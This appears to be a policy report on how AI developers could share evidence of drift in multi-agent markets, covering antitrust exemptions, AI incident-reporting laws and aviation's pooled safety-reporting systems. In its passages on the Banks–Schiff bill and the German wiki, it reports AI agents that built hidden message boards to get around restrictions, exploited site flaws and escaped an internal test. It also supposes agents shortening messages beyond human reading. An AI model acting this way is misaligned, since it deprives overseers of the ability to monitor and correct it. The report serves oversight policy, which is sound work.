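In April 2014 the two agencies said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical material, such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to block them, and not prices, customers, costs or plans.

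The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave such sharing a firmer basis by protecting companies from antitrust claims and some other liability. The law expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it in early 2026 only until 30 September, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework* (2026). A further extension runs to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035, and that 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep that provision.

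Even a permanent extension would not address most of the problem in this report. A stolen password or a flaw in an agent's software can be a cybersecurity threat, but a misunderstanding between two agents about what "delivery in two weeks" means is not one, because neither agent is attacking anything.

The agencies withdrew their more general guidance, the 2000 collaboration guidelines, in December 2024, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing it. The withdrawal did not change the law, and courts can still apply the same factors. But a company's lawyer can no longer point to a current official document that sets out those factors for collaborations in general.

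### What the Banks–Schiff bill would permit

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would exempt some AI cooperation from the antitrust laws. The bill would let two or more "non-Federal entities" exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". Non-Federal entities include private companies generally, so marketplaces and deployers could take part as well as developers.

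The bill lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, where it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it
- a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee, monitor, control or shut down an AI system
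- self-improvement by AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under the bill's definition, other purposes could play no more than an insubstantial part. A company that receives information would be protected only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. The exemption for sharing would not cover price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or any exchange of price or cost information. The 2015 Act has similar exclusions, but also names customer lists and future competitive planning. Banks and Schiff left those two out, so a court would have to rely on the purpose test to stop companies from exchanging them.

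The exemption is an affirmative defence, so someone could still sue a company, which would then have to show that it more likely than not met the conditions. This would discourage careless sharing, but it would leave a cautious company with some of the legal costs it wanted to avoid.

A second provision would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but would not need approval. The public could not obtain the notice. The explicit exclusions for price fixing and boycotts apply only to the sharing provision. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall.

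Sen. Jim Banks's announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention agreements to delay. The bill's supporters include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

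For drift, the fourth kind of risk matters most. If agents shortened their messages until people could no longer read them, overseers would lose some of their ability to monitor the agents, and companies could plausibly share evidence of the change. The message board that OpenAI's agents built would fit even better, because the agents used it to get around restrictions. A market in which agents push prices up by 1 per cent a week would probably not qualify, because overcharging is not a listed risk and the sharing exemption excludes price information, including the sales prices that would reveal the overcharging.

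### The bill's progress through Congress

In June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered a similar text in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), intended for the House's defence bill. His version would require companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department of a coordinated delay. It would also give enforcers more control than the Senate bill, which would send disputes over the exemption to a court. Under Latta's text, the exemption would end if either agency determined that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

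On 13 July Schiff and Banks filed an amendment, which probably contained the exemption, to the Senate's defence bill. The Congressional Record's pages for *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) show that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later. But a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed the next day by 50 to 46, and the Senate had not begun its floor debate by early November, according to MeriTalk. Schumer, the Democratic leader, had objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran, not to its AI provisions.

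Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The past tense, and the word "sought" in the headline, suggest that the exemption had since run into trouble. By early December Congress had not enacted the exemption. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiators still working on a final text, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported a push to add export controls to the year-end bill. It is unclear whether the final text will include the exemption.

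If it does not, the separate Banks–Schiff bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

### The positions of the companies and the enforcers

The dispute intensified on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models. He first proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, which a company can do alone. He then proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. Holland & Knight quote him acknowledging that some of this would need government support, possibly "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Amodei was therefore asking for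 legal protection for a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than permission to exchange safety data.

OpenAI held that its safety talks with other developers needed no exemption. This is compatible with Amodei's view, since safety talks need not include a commitment to slow down. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

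The phrase in that headline comes from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, who told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq. He worried that established companies would use the combination to keep newcomers out. This worry is reasonable, because large developers can afford compliance work that a small one cannot, and the Forum's channel so far serves only its six members. Any scheme that gave only those members a joint picture of the agent market would strengthen them. Ferguson's criticism has less force against a scheme that publishes its findings or accepts any company willing to supply the same data.

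Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more encouraging. He referred to the 2014 statement and suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety. He also said that any leading lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance as well.

Two former antitrust enforcers agreed that Congress did not need to act. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or unvetted products. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

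Kanter is probably right about the law, but a company's lawyers will also consider how sure they can be of that. Khan and Kanter no longer decide whom the government sues. Woodward has a say, but a meeting does not commit him to anything, and neither he nor the FTC can stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Mondaq notes that courts may find federal guidance persuasive in such cases, though it does not bind them. Agencies can only explain exemptions that Congress has created.

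In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts to a question about companies that coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. One wanted prompt replies, and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the matter well. Only one would consider an exemption. The Chamber did not publish the number of answers. It also asked about slowing a rollout, not about sharing records, which might concern the experts less.

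A review letter would suit a log-sharing scheme because the companies could specify each field to be shared, how old the data must be and who may see it. A general policy statement would help companies that lack the money or time to request their own letter. An exemption offers stronger protection once it applies, but the Banks–Schiff version would cover only some kinds of drift.

### Why an agreement to slow down is legally harder

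If Anthropic and OpenAI tell each other that their agents misread delivery dates, and each decides how to correct its own model, they still compete on price, quality and speed. If they instead agree not to release new purchasing agents for six months, customers lose a choice that competition might have given them. A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which is illegal per se if it has no other legitimate purpose.

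Safety may not be a strong defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous for the public. One of the Chamber's experts cited this case to argue that agencies and courts should not accept harm to competition in exchange for any other benefit. A developer could reply that its agreement makes a joint safety project possible and does not merely suppress competition. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would view companies more favourably if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

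Companies that want to go further already have two partial routes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies a rule-of-reason test and limits the damages they can owe. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives stronger protection to voluntary agreements that the President initiates. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the Attorney General must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive option would achieve the same goal. Meetings are ordinarily public, and the Attorney General reports on the agreement every year. The Trump administration has used Section 708 for munitions and nuclear energy.

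Section 708 comes close to the "government mediation" that Amodei mentioned. It also addresses part of Ferguson's objection, because officials and the public can see what the companies are doing. The Banks–Schiff bill would require much less of the companies, allowing a delay on the basis of a confidential notice. Section 708 would be of little use for finding commercial drift, because a slow rise in hardware prices would be hard to present as a matter of national defence.

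Sharing information can sometimes have the same effect as agreeing to slow down. If each developer knows when the others plan to release a model, all of them can wait without an agreement. Whether an exchange is safe therefore depends on which information it includes.

### Which fields could developers share?

The table applies the factors from the earlier case law and guidelines to information that developers might want to exchange. The ratings are judgements, because no court or agency has ruled on such a list. The final row covers the prices of companies that use the developers' agents, rather than the developers' own business.

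| Field | Why it might restrict competition | Legal risk | Safer form that could still reveal drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised failure pattern, such as two readings of a delivery date | It reveals little about prices or plans, though details may identify the model | Low | A technical description without customers' names |
| Counterparty label | Companies can combine it with their own counts to estimate rivals' volumes | Low alone, moderate with volumes | Labels in each company's log, with a neutral body making the comparison |
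| Daily volumes | They are current, company-specific data on output | High | Monthly failure rates, published after a delay and without volumes |
| Future release dates | Rivals could time their own releases accordingly | Very high | Dates of releases that have already happened |
| Prices that agents agree | Competing sellers could use them to align their prices | Very high if they reach sellers | An index that a neutral body computes and withholds from sellers' agents |

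The forms of data sharing with the most legal risk are often unnecessary. In the worked example, monthly counts were enough for the year-on-year comparison, and daily figures would have added legal risk but very little information. Companies can account for the effect of model updates using only past release dates, which are usually public.

Delay lets problems grow before anyone sees them, though this may be tolerable for slow drift. If prices rise by 1 per cent a week and the data are three months old, prices will have risen by about another 14 per cent (1.01^13 ≈ 1.14) before anyone can see the earlier rise. That delay would be far too long for a sudden failure, and companies would do better to send a description of the fault immediately.

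Aggregation is harder to reconcile with detection because a market-wide total makes drift between A's agents and B's less visible. Publishing a separate failure rate for A–B meetings would avoid this, but it would show every reader how well two named products work together. A neutral body could test each pair privately and tell only the two companies when their rate has risen. Each would learn something about the other company's product, but not that company's volumes, customers or plans.

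Exchanging information through a neutral body is not automatically lawful. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software used non-public data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The department's objection did not depend on landlords sending data to one another. A body that collected prices from agents and returned advice to competing sellers would risk the same complaint. One that only looked for drift and reported it to a regulator would have a much better defence.

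An American exemption would not protect any company from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by object or effect. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, list much the same factors as American law, including how sensitive, old and aggregated the data are. But in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) the Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement, and the Court presumes that companies that remain active in the market use what they learn. If rivals disclose their future pricing intentions, a regulator may not need to show any actual effect. Companies can defend a restrictive exchange under Article 101(3), but they must prove that it brings benefits, that consumers receive a fair share of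 them, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. Sharing a monthly failure rate would be much easier to defend under these conditions than sharing a release calendar.

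## Incident reports that AI laws require

A company that reports to a public authority doesn't have to show its rivals anything, so a legal duty to report avoids most of the antitrust problem. It also binds every company it covers, which makes it harder for any of them to leave the reporting to others. By December 2026 the European Union and California had such duties in force, New York's was about to begin, and Congress had several bills before it. But nearly all of these duties begin with an event that one company can recognise as its own, such as a death or a stolen model, and slow drift produces no such event.

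### Who reports what, and how fast

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. One, in *Article 73*, covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, or in the safety parts of regulated products. In 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The other duty, in *Article 55*, already applies. It requires a company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

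In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that members of both parties sponsored in July.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | National authority where the incident happened, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | National authorities notify the Commission at once; no duty to publish |
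| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Access to model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises that risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly report to the legislature and governor |
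| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Close to California's list | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers | California's list, but access to weights and loss of control count without injury | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in danger | Commerce Department; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases | State attorneys general may opt in; anonymised yearly report to Congress and the President from 2028 |

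The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers require no harm, and that an earlier draft allowed 15 days for reporting instead of 72 hours.

Under a simpler bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would designate which models are covered, and their developers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. Moran believed that a separate bill on reporting could pass faster than a broad one, PYMNTS reported. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and may go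 ahead without her Republican co-author, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither bill has become law, and both lapse in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they shorten only the part of the 2026 delays that came after discovery. They would not have helped Anthropic discover its intrusions any sooner, though a deadline could have hastened OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal. But California's definition of an incident would not have covered an agent opening files without injuring anyone. The FRONTIER Act's definition might have covered this as a loss of control, but the report would have gone to the US federal government, not the Australian government.

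### A year of slow change under each definition

Three hypothetical cases show what these definitions would cover. In each, agents from several developers change their joint behaviour over a year, and every agent follows its instructions.

- Hardware prices in an agent marketplace rise by 0.5 per cent a week, or about 30 per cent over the year.
- The agents shorten their messages until their owners' staff can no longer read them.
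- Agents that screen job applicants come to reject more and more people over 50.

| Law | Prices | Messages | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, because buying hardware is not a high-risk use | No, unless a high-risk system causes one of the listed harms | Probably, once it breaches discrimination law, but only after the postponed rules apply |
| Article 55 and the Code | Unlikely, because paying too much is not clearly harm to property | No, because no listed harm has occurred | Possibly, if a developer can link the breach to its model |
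| California and New York | No | Only if a model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Possibly, as a loss of control or as deception | No |

The price case doesn't qualify as a reportable incident, even when the losses are huge. If buyers would have spent $10 billion that year at the original prices, they pay about $1.4 billion extra, which exceeds the American threshold. But that threshold applies to property damage from a single incident, and a seller's agent that asks slightly more than last week's average has also done nothing on the law's short list of required conduct, which includes helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or theft, and escaping the developer's control.

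The messages are harder to classify because the FRONTIER Act's definitions do not explain "loss of control". A developer could argue that it still controls agents it can switch off, whatever language they use. The deception trigger would fit OpenAI's message boards better than it would fit a shorthand that agents adopted to save effort.

Hiring is the only case that an existing legal text would probably cover. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early-warning system for "potentially harmful patterns". But the authority would see the pattern only by comparing reports, and a provider reports only if it finds a breach and a reasonably likely link to its own system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this link is hard to establish for agents, because harm can come from a combination of the model, its tools and other firms' systems. If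 five providers each see the rejection rate for older applicants rise by a percentage point or two, all five may reasonably conclude that they have nothing to report.

Article 73 mentions one kind of pattern, the "widespread infringement", which must break the law and harm the collective interests of people in several member states. If the harm occurs in three or more countries at once, the definition also requires the same operator to be responsible.

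A law can nevertheless cover gradual harm. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the draft guidance, environmental damage is judged against the baseline condition and by its duration, extent and reversibility. A regulator could judge harm to a market the same way if somebody had recorded the baseline, which for the hardware marketplace would be last year's average prices.

Drift may also end in a reportable incident. If the agents' shorthand eventually led a hospital's purchasing system to order the wrong equipment and a patient died, the EU's reporting duties might apply. By then many companies might depend on the shorthand, and the report would describe the wrong order but not the year of changing messages that led to it.

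Some reports are required even when nothing has gone wrong. California's largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the FRONTIER Act would require one every three months. Detecting drift requires this kind of regular reporting, but these summaries would not cover the three cases, which involve agents that customers use and no catastrophic risk as these laws define it.

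### The agents on a German wiki

A real case from 2026 resembled the invented one about messages. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

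The agents averaged fewer than five edits each. Most of the edits would have looked trivial alone, and the scale became clear when the researchers put them together. The researchers could do this because the edits were on a public site and the agents gave their developer's name, which served as a counterparty label. Agents negotiating in private messages would leave outsiders no such record.

Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that the activity on the wiki fell below the AI Act's threshold. OpenAI filed an incident report anyway. In a follow-up, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis questions whether the company was legally required to do so.

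OpenAI's agents had reportedly also used RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, to communicate. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of this incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported. OpenAI therefore appears to have handled two rather similar events differently, and an authority that counted only formal reports would have seen only one of them.

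### How many reports authorities have received

No authority appears to have published a total number of incident reports. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received the DseWiki report but would not say when. California's anonymised yearly summaries start in 2027.

Officials also know more than formal reports show. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about that month's disclosures before publishing them, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI had not said in its technical report whether it warned any authority.

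Lawyers disagree about which incidents the duty covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that other legal experts question whether the Act applies to such cases. One possible reason is that the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test.

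### What the EU can demand without an incident

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the Act against their providers since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if nothing has gone wrong. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make such a request and can formally alert it to a risk.

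The Commission can then evaluate the model itself. An EU implementing regulation covers access through programming interfaces or source code and the use of independent experts. If a provider breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model restricted or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission nevertheless says its first choice is informal talks about compliance.

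The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data, and a separate set to developers of some of the most advanced models concerned safety and security.

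In October the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews reported that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the safety requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release.

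Only the question about monitoring comes close to covering drift, and it apparently concerned how companies monitor their models, not what the records contain. The Commission could probably go further, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's effects on the Union market and on society, and providers have to assess that risk. On this reading, the Commission could ask every large developer for monthly failure rates, broken down by the developer of the other agent in the interaction.

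The companies may not have these figures for past months, so the Commission would have to tell them in advance what to count. Article 91 also applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use it to get the marketplace's sales records or the logs of a company that runs a downloaded model.

Evaluating one model at a time would miss the group effects found in the naming game and similar experiments. But the Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it obtained access to several developers' models, it could put them in one simulated market and watch them over many rounds. A developer can already do this with rivals' public models, though usually without seeing their full reasoning. The test would show how drift could arise, but the Commission would still need market data to know whether drift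 had actually occurred.

### Pooling what regulators already hold

Gardhouse and colleagues examine how well the AI Act fits agents and find a "many-hands problem". Model developers, companies that build agents, deployers and toolmakers each control part of the system, and none has a complete view of the resulting risk. The Act gives each role its own duties, on the assumption that companies further down the chain can manage risks using what their suppliers disclose. Many toolmakers fall outside its main categories. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that when agents from different companies interact, an effective response requires "ecosystem-level information that no single actor can obtain on its own".

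The paper first proposes that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that authorities already collect under the Act. This would take fewer resources than a new reporting system, and the law already requires some of it, since national authorities must pass serious incident reports to the Commission. Developers also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each major model, and providers of high-risk systems will have to register those systems in an EU database.

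Someone with all these documents could find connections that individual companies miss. If several developers' incident reports had named Irregular, an official could have linked the faulty tests before the press did. The documents would be much less useful for finding drift, because they describe models and single failures, not routine dealings between agents. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that much of the Act's reporting happens before a product reaches the market, so a report can be accurate when filed and still miss how an agent later behaves. They recommend ongoing visibility into agents in use, a form of regulator-held telemetry, but do not specify which records it would contain.

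Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, working on much more than agents, while METR had 30 for a far narrower task. Senior technical posts at the Office paid $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR. Monthly counts would suit the Office better than raw logs, which it would not have enough staff to read.

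### Objections to mandatory reports

One objection is that companies will have to report the same event several times. An intrusion by a developer's agents could fall under a five-day limit in the EU and a 72-hour limit in New York, with different forms and definitions. Lawmakers have partly addressed this. Article 73 narrows the duty for some providers that already report under equivalent EU laws, and the draft guidance covers such overlaps, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. California's emergency office may recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. Some duplication is worth keeping, since two companies that report the same failed deal each supply their side of the record. The reports would need a shared reference, or an official might count one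 failure as two.

Incident reports can reveal trade secrets or unrepaired flaws, so the FRONTIER Act would restrict them to officials with a specific need to know and publish only anonymised totals. This is reasonable for a single report about a stolen model, but it could make patterns across reports harder to find unless the department also assigned some analysts to read all the reports together. Outsiders couldn't do this analysis because they would see only the totals.

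Liability is probably the strongest reason for a company to interpret its reporting duties narrowly. A report can give a plaintiff the date and cause of an incident, and proof that the company knew about it. The EU's Code of Practice states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Article 73 lets companies file an incomplete report first and correct it later, but neither provision prevents lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section would not grant immunity, though companies that fail to report could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

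Penalties work when an authority can later prove that a company knew about an incident. They give the company no reason to look for a gradual change, and even some reason not to, because the duty to report begins only when the company knows about an incident. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots' mistakes and responded by protecting many of the people who report them.

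## Aviation's pooled safety reports

American aviation began protecting people who report mistakes after one airline's warning failed to reach another. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. The crew told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). AI executives, including OpenAI's, now cite aviation as a precedent for sharing safety information. It is a strong precedent for persuading people to report, but a much weaker one for ensuring that someone acts on the reports.

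### How NASA handles a report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and also runs air traffic control, pays for it, but the space agency NASA receives the reports. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would hesitate to trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the steps:

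1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker submits a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event into one record.
4. They select some reports for detailed analysis and may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA removes identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
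6. The finished record enters a public database.

NASA matches reports of the same event before it deletes the names. Whoever runs a pool of reports about AI agents would need to do the same, or they might never link two deployers' accounts of the same misread delivery date.

The reporter gets limited immunity in return. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the pilot broke it inadvertently, filed the report within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The rules also bar the FAA from asking NASA who was involved and NASA from disclosing it.

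This protection covers individuals, which could be useful in AI too. In May 2026, some OpenAI employees knew that the company's agents were leaving one another messages. Under a similar scheme, any of those employees could have told an outside body without waiting for the company to decide. The scheme would protect the company less, because waiving a regulator's penalties doesn't stop customers from suing.

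NASA received 106,087 aviation safety reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day, and more than 2 million from 1976 through 2023. Most describe events that harmed nobody. Most AI reporting duties now in force would not cover such events. In the ten years to 2023, NASA issued roughly one alert for every 600 reports.

One alert in 2023 concerned a navigation beacon's holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed the loop running in different directions. Each chart would have looked fine on its own. NASA could not order a correction, but the FAA said it would make one.

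Analysts cannot study every report in depth. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that analysts fully processed only about 20 per cent of reports, and that the programme's director blamed funding that had stayed flat since 1997. The share may have changed since then.

### Combining the airlines' records

Voluntary reports contain only what somebody noticed and bothered to write down. Aircraft also record speed, altitude and warnings, and many airlines analyse these recordings. *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2008) counted 20 US airlines that routinely analysed such recordings and 61 with programmes for pilots' reports. None had a robust way to compare itself with the rest of the industry.

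The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. It combines airlines' flight-data recordings and staff reports with radar, weather and airport data. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, receives the airlines' data, removes identifying details and gives participants the combined results. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines.

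Each airline signs a memorandum about exchanging de-identified data. In return, it receives studies that outsiders cannot see (Rosenkrans, 2009, *Common Cause*). This exchange is close to the reciprocity rule that the Frontier Model Forum's papers leave out. Airlines also cannot base discipline on the staff reports that their voluntary programmes accept.

These terms limit some safety officials' access to the data. The NTSB needs approval from the programme's executive board to obtain confidential data, and the board reviews what the NTSB may publish. After a fatal Colgan Air crash in 2009, Congress wanted FAA inspectors to have a comprehensive database, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2013). In a later audit, DOT OIG said it had found in 2013 that inspectors still had only limited access to the confidential part. Wider access might have helped the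 inspectors, but it might also have made airlines less willing to contribute.

The best early evidence for pooling is a search for a rare type of event. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that analysts searched 5.4 million records in 10 days, and that any one airline's database would probably have contained at most one case. Most of those records came from ASRS and two government accident and incident databases, so the search is better evidence for combining written reports than for combining the airlines' confidential recordings. It also depended on people having described the event, and people don't write reports about changes as small as a seller's agent asking 1 per cent more than last week.

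The recordings have been useful for more routine problems. ASIAS analysts studied ground-proximity warnings and the commands that collision-avoidance equipment gives pilots. AeroSafety World later reported that the programme's work had led to seven industry safety measures, most of them meant to reduce unnecessary collision-avoidance commands.

### What the records showed before the 2025 collision

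On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Six weeks later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that investigators had found 15,214 earlier close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there (FlightGlobal, 2025).

The NTSB's final report confirms the figure. ASIAS analysts examined 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases, or about 1 in 62, an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

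Radar does not show whether the pilots could see each other and had agreed to keep apart, which is a permitted way of separating aircraft. Many of the 15,214 encounters may therefore have been routine, though that is less likely for the 85.

Before the collision, several organisations had part of this evidence.

| Organisation | What it had | Why it missed the risk |
|---|---|---|
| US Army | A reporting system with no near misses from the area | It did not take part in ASIAS, request FAA data or monitor recordings of its helicopters' flights |
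| PSA Airlines | Its own reports and recordings, and ASIAS results | It had no access to the radar data on close encounters |
| ASIAS | Airlines' data and access to radar data on close encounters | It did not actively monitor the radar data |
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar data, controllers' reports and most other sources | Its reviews mostly checked whether people had followed the rules |

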